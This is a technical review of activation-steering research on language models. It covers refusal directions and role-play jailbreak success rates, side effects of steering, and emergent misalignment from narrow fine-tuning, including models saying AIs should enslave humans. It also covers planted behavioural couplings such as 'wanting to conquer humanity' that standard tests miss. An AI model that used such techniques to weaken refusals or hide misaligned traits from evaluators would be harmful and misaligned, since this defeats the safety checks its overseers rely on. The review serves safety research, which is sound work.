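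Refusal features can also suppress a correct answer without producing an open refusal. Anthropic's interpretability team describes an example on the Transformer Circuits Thread. When a multiple-choice question follows a statement of harmful intent, the model sometimes picks a wrong option even though it has the information to pick the right one. A "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when an assistant detects harm and offers an alternative, interferes with the attention heads that select the answer, so the correct and incorrect options get similar amounts of attention.

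This interaction follows from how attention works. An attention head calculates how much to read from an earlier token by multiplying a vector from the current token with a vector from the earlier one, so the effect of a feature at one token depends on which features are active at the other.

### Steering refusal and persona together

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering unrelated behaviours can also accidentally weaken or strengthen refusal, largely depending on how the steering direction overlaps with the refusal direction.

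Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, steered refusal and a second direction, separately and together. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens through attention. When a probe detected harm in a prompt, the researchers amplified the refusal direction throughout the reply. They measured attack success, the percentage of harmful requests for which another model judged the reply unsafe.

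Steering the model to amplify refusal worked less well against jailbreaks that make it play a character. Their success rate fell from 81.5% to 30.0%, while that of another type of attack fell from 98.0% to 5.0%. Of the 200 steered replies, 169 opened with a refusal or disclaimer, up from 13 without steering, but some then complied. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the model returns to complying because the persona is still in the prompt. Amplifying refusal further only produced broken text.

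They therefore calculated a persona direction, the average change that the role-play framing makes to the activations for a harmful request. In a simpler set-up that steered a single layer, they tested all four combinations:

| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Refusal not amplified | Refusal amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Persona not suppressed | 81.5% | 38.0% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% | 17.5% |

Amplifying refusal alone lowers attack success by 43.5 percentage points, and suppressing the persona alone lowers it by 2. If these effects added up, the two together would leave 36.0%. The actual figure is 17.5%, so the interaction is

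I = 17.5 − 38.0 − 79.5 + 81.5 = −18.5 percentage points

The outcome measured here is successful attacks, so a negative interaction means the combination protects better than expected from the separate effects. Suppressing the persona reduces successful attacks by 2 points without refusal amplification and by 20.5 points with it. Someone studying the persona direction alone would probably have dismissed it as irrelevant.

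The result doesn't depend on the scale, because the interaction is also negative in log-odds (−0.93) and in ratios. Treating the 200 prompts per condition as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly −30 to −7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is less certain that the second direction represents a persona, because it contains everything the role-play framing adds to a prompt, including its length and wording. None of the four conditions amplifies refusal while suppressing a random direction, so they can't show whether a second disturbance of any kind would help. The scores also don't show whether the persona lowers the activity of the refusal direction or only weakens its effect on the rest of the reply.

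### Different results in other architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same four conditions on three other models: Mistral-7B, a transformer; RWKV-6, a recurrent model; and Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers. The Mistral test used a stronger persona attack. The first four numeric columns show attack success rates, and the last two show the interaction calculated from them.

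| Model | Neither | Refusal amplified | Persona suppressed | Both | I (points) | I (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 81.5% | 38.0% | 79.5% | 17.5% | −18.5 | −0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 77.0% | 96.0% | 5.0% | −71.0 | −3.85 |
| RWKV-6 | 19.0% | 8.0% | 77.5% | 57.0% | −9.5 | +0.04 |
| Zamba2 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | +3.3 | undefined |

Mistral has by far the largest interaction. Neither change does much alone, but together they stop nearly all the attacks. This result comes from a single run. Against the milder role-play attack, both changes together lowered Mistral's attack success rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

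In Mistral, the refusal and persona directions are almost at right angles in the output of the attention step, where this steering took place. Bosco and Srinivasan describe them as independent levers. A researcher can change one without directly changing the other, but their effects on behaviour are far from independent. In the residual stream, the two directions are strongly aligned (cosine similarity of about 0.75), so suppressing the persona there also cancels much of the push towards refusal, and the combined defence fails completely.

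RWKV-6 shows the opposite pattern for the persona direction. Suppressing this direction raises attack success from 19.0% to 77.5%, and adding refusal amplification lowers it only to 57.0%. The interaction is −9.5 percentage points but almost exactly zero in log-odds, so the two effects are nearly additive on that scale, even though the combination is a bad defence. The harm probe missed all of these attacks, so the researchers had to apply the steering without it.

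Suppressing the persona in RWKV-6 may do harm mainly because that part of the model is sensitive to almost any disturbance. In a separate test with a different attack, a random push at the same place raised attack success from 47.5% to 82.5%.

The Zamba2 figures provide very little evidence about interactions. No attacks succeeded without steering, so no defence could lower the success rate, and with 60 prompts the difference between 5.0% and 8.3% is only two replies. The direction of the difference also depends on the strength of the steering. At a lower refusal strength, which for unclear reasons did more damage, attack success was 26.7% with refusal amplification alone and 18.3% with persona suppression added.

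Even in Falcon-Mamba, developers could return a fixed refusal whenever the probe detects harm. This is simpler than steering and worked as well in a test with a different attack.

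## What else changes when one behaviour is steered or trained?

Steering one behaviour can change others, including refusal. Ong and colleagues measured these effects among 67 behaviours in three open models. Fine-tuning a model on one behaviour also sometimes brings out another that does not appear in the training data.

### The cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each, Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a direction only if steering with it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, which left 52 directions in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

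A prompt can reveal a side effect only if the affected behaviour could come up in the reply. Empathy, for instance, rarely comes up in a reply about sorting a list, so the 96 prompts covered six kinds of situation, including ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), broken code, angry customers and questions that might be harmful. For each direction, the researchers found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stayed coherent. They generated four replies to each prompt at each of five strengths in that range. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.

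Each entry in the resulting matrix gives the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. For one prompt p, the researchers fit a straight line to the 20 scores for j, with steering strength on the horizontal axis. Its slope is

bᵢⱼₚ = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the strength used for a reply, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the reply's score. They average the slopes over all prompts and multiply by wᵢ, the width of the range of strengths:

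Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ × mean(bᵢⱼₚ)

If the average score for initiative rises steadily from 2.0 at the most negative steering strength to 2.4 at the most positive, the entry is +0.4. Entries that are indistinguishable from zero after correcting for the thousands of tests count as zero.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50% of the tested pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest was a 1.09-point rise in initiative after steering towards clear explanations of policy. Steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only nine. In a small control test, steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in general.

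The scores may not measure what their labels suggest. When one of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the most important behaviours, the ratings met the study's standard for agreement with the AI judge on only four. However, a second AI judge ranked replies much as the first did (correlation 0.93).

### One pattern behind most of the side effects

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end, and punchy writing and minimal answers are at the other. Much of what looks like hundreds of separate side effects is therefore a single shift between terse and elaborate replies. A study that steers towards "initiative" and another that steers towards "giving examples" may largely be studying the same thing.

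The judge may have given longer replies higher scores on everything, but this would not fully explain the pattern, because Ong and colleagues found that reply length accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects. Overlapping definitions are not a sufficient explanation either, because in replies without steering, the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores explains only about 10% of the variance.

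About half of the significant effects are mostly due to something other than the main pattern, including most of those on safety behaviours in the Gemma models. In Qwen, the effects on safety behaviours follow the pattern more closely. A developer who makes replies more detailed might therefore have more reason to recheck refusals in Qwen than in Gemma.

### How A can raise B while B lowers A

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). When the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both halves showed the same reversal for 95 to 100% of these pairs.

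A reversal can occur even when an activation has just two numbers. Suppose steering A adds 1 to the first number and steering B adds 1 to the second. If the score for A is the first number minus the second, and the score for B is their sum, then steering A raises B's score by 1, but steering B lowers A's score by 1.

| Steering | Change in score for A | Change in score for B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | +1 | +1 |
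| B only | −1 | +1 |
| Both | 0 | +2 |

Each direction raises its own behaviour, but direction A also raises behaviour B, while direction B lowers behaviour A. The side effects are asymmetric because the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction that best measures it. The features don't interact here, since the last row is the sum of the other two. Asymmetric side effects are therefore not evidence that features interact.

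The two steering directions in this example are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero and predicts neither side effect. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, also gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A, so at least one prediction is wrong whenever the two effects have opposite signs. In the real matrices, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting. The best of five variants reached 23%, and the best variant differed between models.

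Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusals, so a developer can't treat a low cosine similarity as proof that a direction is safe. Li and colleagues blamed overlap with the refusal direction for safety side effects. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because Li and colleagues tested jailbreaks while Ong and colleagues scored replies to borderline requests.

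### Forecasting side effects without steering

The matrix took about 128,000 steered replies per model. Ong and colleagues also tried to predict it from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies, without steering at all. They trained two things on these replies:

- a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which predicts its score from the activations four or five layers after the steering layer
- a linear map W, which predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer

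The forecast for the effect of steering i on behaviour j is

forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

The map carries the steering direction vᵢ forward to the later layer, where the probe measures how much of behaviour j it contains. Because v and r are different, the forecast effect of steering A on B can differ from that of steering B on A.

The researchers left out one steered behaviour at a time and compared the predicted order of its side effects with the measured order. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

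| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar steered behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast clearly improves on cosine similarity but is far from the limit. Copying does better but requires having already measured the matrix. Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Replacing the map's predicted change in activations with the actual change after steering helped little.

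The method got the direction of change right for 68%, 78% and 71% of the side effects it predicted to be in the largest tenth, in the three models respectively. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods are small enough to be chance. Opposite-sign pairs tended to have mid-sized effects, which may be why they did not lower cosine similarity's accuracy more here. The method's main advantages over cosine similarity are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours for which no steering direction works.

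The forecast is worse at predicting the size of side effects. A simple list of which behaviours usually change a lot identifies the largest side effects better than the forecast does. Which behaviour is affected alone explains 34 to 49% of the variance in size, compared with 5 to 15% for which behaviour is steered. Some behaviours seem to change easily whatever the researcher steers.

### What the matrix leaves out

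Each entry in the matrix comes from steering one direction, so the matrix shows how much a single change affects other behaviours but not how two changes interact. In Falcon-Mamba, for example, suppressing the persona direction had little effect alone but a much larger one once refusal was amplified. A matrix like this one would include only the first effect.

Adding two rows of the matrix predicts the effect of steering both behaviours only if they don't interact. The forecasting method relies on the same assumption, because its forecast for vᵢ + vₖ is always the sum of the two separate forecasts. The limits of the scale alone could make that sum wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards resolving the user's problem raised the score for giving examples by 1.04 points, and steering towards initiative raised it by 0.91. The sum is 1.95 points, on a scale that spans only 3.

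The data also can't reliably show how cross-effects depend on context. Ong and colleagues separated the results for Gemma-3-4B by prompt type and subtracted each pair's average effect. The remaining differences correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the data. An effect may well be stronger in coding than in customer support, but 16 prompts of each type are too few to measure such differences well.

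### Side effects on safety tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered fewer behaviours but compared five methods. Their benchmark, which they originally called SteeringControl, covers 18 datasets. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to remove refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias, and checked what else changed. Their summary measure is

entanglement = √ mean[(score with steering − score without steering)²]

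where the mean covers all datasets outside the target. Squaring removes the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as an equal amount of harm.

Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, were affected most, and the largest decline was 76% relative to no steering. Removing refusals consistently made these behaviours worse. Removing refusals also severely affected moral judgement and agreement with toxic statements in Llama but had a negligible effect on them in Qwen, so jailbreaking a model does not always make it more toxic. Reducing hallucinations shifted political opinions to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

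Both studies find that some behaviours are easily disturbed whatever the researcher steers, and that it is harder to generalise about whether a side effect increases or decreases a behaviour. Siu and colleagues add that this can depend on how the researcher builds the steering vector. When they steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, a vector from principal component analysis also reduced contradictions with the supplied text, while one from multiple-choice examples increased them.

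Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause of these side effects, but they did not test this, and shared processing in later layers could produce the same results. They found that steering only when a prompt resembles the intended targets usually gave a better trade-off but did not eliminate the side effects.

It is unclear how much of the unwanted change developers can avoid. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that the part of a steering vector that damages safety contributes little to its intended effect, so developers can remove that part. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested a broader set of side effects and found that they generally grow with the intended effect. No activation steering method in that study had a better trade-off between the two than prompting the model.

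### When narrow training has broad effects

Training can also change behaviours nobody aimed at, as when training for warmth increased sycophancy. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. In some answers, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

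Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns something from the apparent intent behind the code. It may become more like a character who would secretly sabotage a user's program.

Evidence from inside models supports this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared SAE features before and after such training in four open models. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features for the assistant's identity became less active. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and almost restored normal behaviour in misaligned ones. These steering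 results show that single features have a lot of influence, but training changes many features at once, and the results don't show how those changes combine.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a related structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf told the model that a speaker was either reckless or cautious, had it process the same text in both cases, and extracted the activation directions that separated the two. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the extracted directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result doesn't show that developers can train that behaviour without causing broader misalignment.

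Nadaf also reports that sets of training data interact. With the total amount of bad data fixed, training on data spread across four subjects caused more misalignment than merging the weight changes from separate training runs. The greater variety of the data did not fully explain the difference.

### Creating a coupling with documents

These studies began with links that already existed in the models. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created new ones. They use *behavioural coupling* to mean that fine-tuning a model on one behaviour also brings out another. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours:

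| Character | Behaviour they later trained | Behaviour they only measured |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | preferring owls | preferring acacia trees |
| Quanquer | interest in quantum research | wanting to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | explaining science like a rubber duck | discouraging human friendships |

For each character, they had another model write 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the mixture to predict the next token, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour. For Ducky, these were science questions answered in the style of a rubber duck.

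The models also began to show the second behaviour. After training on science explanations, for example, the Ducky models urged users to give up their friends. The rates below are for the second behaviour across both models and all three characters.

| | No training on the first behaviour | Training on the first behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0% | 0% |
| Documents | 0% | 23–93% |

This is a conjunction like the one in the invented flattery example, but between two stages of training instead of two features. The interaction is 23 to 93 percentage points, which is the whole effect. Its size in log-odds is undefined because the other three rates are zero. Two other AI judges rescored the replies and found the same pattern.

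### Is the effect specific to the trained behaviour?

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether any further fine-tuning would bring out the second behaviour. They fine-tuned the document-trained Qwen models on behaviours that were similar to the first but that the documents had not paired with the second. For instance, they trained the Acaciawl model to prefer cats or eagles instead of owls. Across six such tests, the second behaviour appeared in 0 to 10% of replies, compared with 49 to 93% after training on the paired behaviour.

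This test is weaker for Acaciawl because the instructions for writing the documents said that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. The model may therefore have learned from the documents that liking eagles and liking acacias don't go together. The instructions for the other two characters did not rule out such alternatives, so those results are better evidence that couplings are naturally selective.

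Couplings can also be asymmetric, like the side effects of steering. When Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen on the second behaviour instead, the first appeared in 100% of replies for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but 0% for Ducky. The answers that discouraged friendships were written in an ordinary style, so they may have trained the model not to talk like a duck, though Hahm and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

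### Couplings that form a chain

Two behaviours can become coupled even if no document mentions both. For each character, Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that paired its second behaviour with a third. The documents for Ducky described someone who wants the user all to themselves and, to cause trouble between friends, recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. An AI judge checked 8,097 of the 8,098 documents in the three collections and found none that paired the first behaviour with the third. The researchers read the remaining document themselves.

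After fine-tuning on the first behaviour alone, the third appeared in 64% of replies for Ducky, 71% for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl. It never appeared with only the documents or only the fine-tuning. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky, so a developer searching for the two together would have found nothing.

The natural explanation is a causal chain, in which the first behaviour activates the second and the second activates the third. But document training could also have linked the first and third directly, for instance by merging the descriptions into one character. Blocking the second behaviour would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the third depends on it. In a separate experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained the models to stop producing the second behaviour before fine-tuning them on the first. The first still appeared in 98 to 100% of replies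 and the second in none. They did not try this on the chains.

### Prompting and steering can reveal a coupling

A system prompt that specifies only the first behaviour can also bring out the second, without further training. With such a prompt, the Qwen models trained on the documents showed the second behaviour in 56% of replies for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky. The rate varied with the prompt's wording, and three similar prompts for Quanquer gave 58%, 62% and 21%. A model that had not been trained on the documents never showed the second behaviour.

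Steering had a similar effect. Adding the first behaviour's direction produced the second behaviour in up to 60% of replies for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. These are the highest rates from a search over all 32 layers and many steering strengths, with only ten replies per setting, so they probably overstate the typical effect. Steering the original model in the same way never produced the second behaviour.

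Hahm and colleagues removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector, in case the two directions overlapped. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of replies. The steering vector no longer contained that direction at the layer where they added it, but later layers could have produced the second behaviour in response to the first. Someone relying on cosine similarity would again wrongly conclude that steering one behaviour would not affect the other.

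### Why testing current behaviour is not enough

A developer who tested one of these models after document training would have found nothing wrong, because the second behaviour appeared in none of the replies and scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. These tests cover only the bottom-left cell of the table above, and the coupling appears in the bottom-right cell. Testing how a model behaves now doesn't show how it will behave after another change.

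Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe a similar problem with emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Models given further training on 10,000 harmless conversations also passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers when prompts contained such cues.

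Screening the planned training data may not be enough either. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to compare training data with the directions for unwanted traits and flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. This could catch data that already shows signs of the trait, but it might miss Ducky's coupling. Ducky's fine-tuning data contained only cheerful science explanations, and the coupling remained when the researchers removed the overlap between directions.

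A better test would deliberately change one behaviour at a time, by prompting or steering, and record the effects on many others in a cross-effect matrix. Comparing matrices from before and after a stage of training could reveal new couplings. It would only find couplings between the behaviours measured, though, and few developers would think to check for links between behaviours that seem unrelated.

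Nobody yet knows how common such hidden couplings are in commercial models. In the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, synthetic documents made up half of the text in the first stage, and nearly all of them described the pairing explicitly. Real training data contains far more text and many characters whose traits conflict, which could weaken any one coupling or create many that are harder to find.

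## Do steering vectors add up when several are applied at once?

Developers often want several changes at once, such as a model that is warmer but flatters less. The simplest approach is to extract a steering vector for each trait and add them both:

h′ = h + αa + βb

Adding two steering vectors can go wrong in four ways. If one vector is much longer than the other, it dominates the sum. If the two point partly in opposite directions, they partly cancel. The sum may also push the activation outside the range that later layers normally receive. Finally, those layers may respond nonlinearly, so that the second vector has a different effect when the first is also applied. The first two problems come from the geometry of the vectors and would occur even if the rest of the model were linear.

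### Length and angle

Suppose that vector a has length 6, vector b has length 2, and their cosine similarity is −0.5. Each vector moves the activation along its own direction by its full length, and along the other's direction by its length times the cosine. Adding both gives

movement along a = 6 + 2 × (−0.5) = 5

movement along b = 2 + 6 × (−0.5) = −1

If the strength of each trait depends on the movement along its vector, the model shows a's trait almost as strongly as with a alone, but shows less of b's trait than with no steering at all. The result changes a lot with the angle:

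| Cosine | Length of the sum | Movement along a (6 alone) | Movement along b (2 alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 | 5 | −1 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 7 | 5 |

Rescaling both vectors to length 4 stops one from dominating the other, but they still partly cancel. At a cosine of −0.5, the activation would move by 4 − 2 = 2 in each vector's direction, half as far as with that vector alone.

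Real vectors can come close to these values. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for five personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B. The longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and the dominant trait changed with depth. Among five conversational tones at layer 14, the cosines between pairs of vectors ranged from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic).

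In the worked example, the two vectors' effects add, so there is no interaction, even though b's trait ends up lower. Along b, vector a alone moves the activation by −3, vector b alone moves it by 2, and the two together move it by −1. The trait falls because vector a has a cross-effect on it, which could have been found by measuring b's trait while steering with a alone.

### Warmth and sycophancy

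The same thing happens with a real pair of traits. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered a model away from sycophancy and towards warmth, and published all four scores for each trait:

| Score | No steering | Away from sycophancy | Towards warmth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 |

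Steering away from sycophancy also removed more than half of the warmth, and the warmth vector was too weak to restore it, so the combination did not produce a warm model. The interaction for warmth is 30.0 − 26.5 − 66.0 + 61.5 = −1.0. This is close to zero, so the single-vector results predict the combined warmth score almost exactly.

The proposed remedy measures how much of each steering vector an activation contains, then sets those two amounts to chosen values. With both traits steered, this raised the warmth score to 43.0 and left sycophancy at 51.5. The method still adds a multiple of each vector to the activation, so its advantage must come from choosing better multiples. But warmth stayed well below its unsteered level, which suggests that removing sycophancy from this model reduces warmth somewhat, however carefully the vectors are combined.

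Ogasawara and colleagues also varied the strength of one trait and recorded how much the score for another changed. For closely aligned pairs, such as power-seeking and coordinating with other AIs, the standard deviation of the other trait's score averaged 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with their method. Traits with vectors almost at right angles interfered less but still weren't fully independent. For wealth-seeking and short-sightedness (cosine 0.03), the standard deviations with plain addition were 0.57 and 0.32.

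### Pushing activations too far

A model's activations tend to stay within a small, curved part of the space, which researchers call a manifold. Adding a steering vector moves them in a straight line, which can take them off the manifold. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight steering with steering along the curve in four settings. Following the curve gave smooth transitions between neighbouring concepts, while the straight path gave outputs unlike those the model normally produces. Adding several vectors at once makes leaving the manifold more likely because their sum is usually longer than any one of them. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 6 have a sum of length about 8.5.

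*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a way to try to keep activations within their usual range during steering. Chia, Wong and Pan run 500 prompts through the model, find the directions along which its activations vary most at each layer, and remove the part of each steering vector that lies outside those directions. They then add each trimmed vector at the layer that works best for it. Trimming restricts the vectors' directions but not their size, so a large enough sum can still push activations outside the normal range. It can also remove part of the trait, particularly if the model rarely shows it, and make two vectors more similar.

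The best direction for a trait may also depend on where the activation starts. *Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped activations into clusters and computed a vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the single vector computed for the whole dataset, so a vector extracted from an unsteered model may be a poor choice after another vector has moved the activation. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) deals with this by learning each new vector from activations that already include the earlier ones. Without this step, the model showed all the intended traits significantly less often. The step could be correcting for a nonlinear response, or just for overlap between the vectors.

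### Every method weakened the traits

In July 2026, Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of applying two vectors. They extracted vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhetorical questions and formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tuned a layer and strength for each. They then tried:

- adding the vectors after removing the second one's overlap with the first (orthogonalised)
- adding each vector at a different layer
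- averaging the two vectors at their tuned strengths
- rescaling both to the same length and averaging them, at layer 16 or layer 20

An AI judge scored style and coherence from 0 to 100. With one vector, the average style score was about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. The table shows how many points each style lost on average when a second vector was also applied.

| Method | Qwen: loss | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss | Llama: coherence |
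|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average, tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average, equal lengths, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average, equal lengths, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost more than 15 points, and one style often dominated the other. Rescaling the vectors to equal lengths did not prevent this. At layer 20, the average gap between the two styles was still about 13 points in both models.

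Some of the loss occurs because averaging two vectors halves the strength of each. The styles would probably fade even if the vectors didn't interfere with each other. This weakening also helps explain why the equal-length averages stayed coherent. In tests with up to four vectors, their coherence rose as more were added, probably because each vector's share of a fixed total strength kept shrinking.

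The orthogonalised method adds the vectors at close to full strength, so reduced strength doesn't explain its results. It also removes the vectors' overlap, yet the styles still weakened and the text became much less coherent. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector to keep coherence at 75 or above when used alone, so a plausible cause is that the combined push is too large. Testing one vector scaled to the length of the sum would show whether the second trait matters or only the size of the push.

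Subbiah and colleagues suggest that putting the vectors in different layers amplifies both and makes the text incoherent. But the same-layer methods that produced coherent text also steered less strongly. Compared with the orthogonalised sum, using different layers did slightly better in Qwen and slightly worse in Llama. This comparison is unclear, because the orthogonalised method also used different layers whenever the two styles had different best layers. The researchers considered only layers 16 and 20, and if both styles had the same best layer, they moved one vector to the layer next to it.

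### Vectors that combined well

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, reached a more positive conclusion. They steered four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, towards another language, complying with requests and short answers. They added the language vector at an early layer and the other two at a middle layer, where each worked best or nearly best alone. The vectors were almost at right angles to each other.

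Kang and colleagues use a harmonic mean to combine success on each attribute with the relevance of the reply, so failure on one attribute pulls down the total score. On average, in all four models, steering for language and compliance together scored higher than prompting for both, and steering for all three attributes also beat prompting. Steering for language and conciseness generally did worse than prompting. They note that the vectors for these two attributes overlap slightly in later layers, but describe the link between the angle separating vectors and steering success as preliminary.

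*PERSONA* (2026) also reports two vectors that add with little loss, one for being inventive and one for being nervous, which are nearly perpendicular. Applied separately, they gave scores of 88.4 and 45.6 for their own traits, and added together they gave 87.9 and 44.8. This is one selected pair, but it shows that two vectors can keep almost all of their separate effects when combined.

### Attributes, layers or the measure of success?

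Much of the disagreement comes from how success is measured. Subbiah and colleagues ask whether a trait stays as strong in combination as when its vector is applied alone, while Kang and colleagues mainly ask whether steering beats prompting. Two vectors could each lose a third of their effect when combined and still beat prompting. Prompting is also easy to beat on compliance, because the prompted models often refused.

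The choice of attributes probably matters too, since the inventive and nervous pair passed the stricter test. A model can change its language without changing much of what it says, whereas two writing styles may require conflicting wording in the same sentence. Zeng and colleagues found that the outcome for a pair of traits depended on whether each was natural to the model or needed steering. A natural trait may still appear when traits are combined simply because the model would have shown it anyway.

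Some pairs may also need a direction that neither vector supplies. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight contested personality categories from Carl Jung's psychology, which they use only as labels. They extracted a direction from fictional characters who scored high on two categories together, then found the closest weighted sum of the two single-category directions. With the joint direction scaled to length 1, the remainder averaged 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. With unrelated categories, the remainder was about twice as long.

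A remainder of 0.38 still means a cosine similarity of about 0.92 between the joint direction and the best sum, though Zai and colleagues call the remainder substantial. They extracted each direction from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters, so some of the remainder may be noise. They did not test whether the sum steers the model as well as the joint direction does.

The effect of layer choice is the hardest to judge, because Kang and colleagues separated language from the other attributes by several layers but did not report results for the same pairs at a single layer. Their three-attribute test also put compliance and conciseness at the same layer, so success in that test doesn't require a separate layer for every vector. Settling the question would require testing the same vectors at the same strengths while changing only the layers.

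### Rotating instead of adding

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, turns the activation towards the desired traits instead of adding a fixed vector. It first builds one subspace that contains the directions for all the traits. For each token, it then checks whether the activation points away from each trait:

gₖ = max(0, −h · bₖ)

Here bₖ is the direction for trait k, scaled to length one. If gₖ is zero, the token already leans towards the trait and needs no correction. The method sums the directions, each weighted by its gₖ, to get a target direction t. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to point along t, without changing that part's length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

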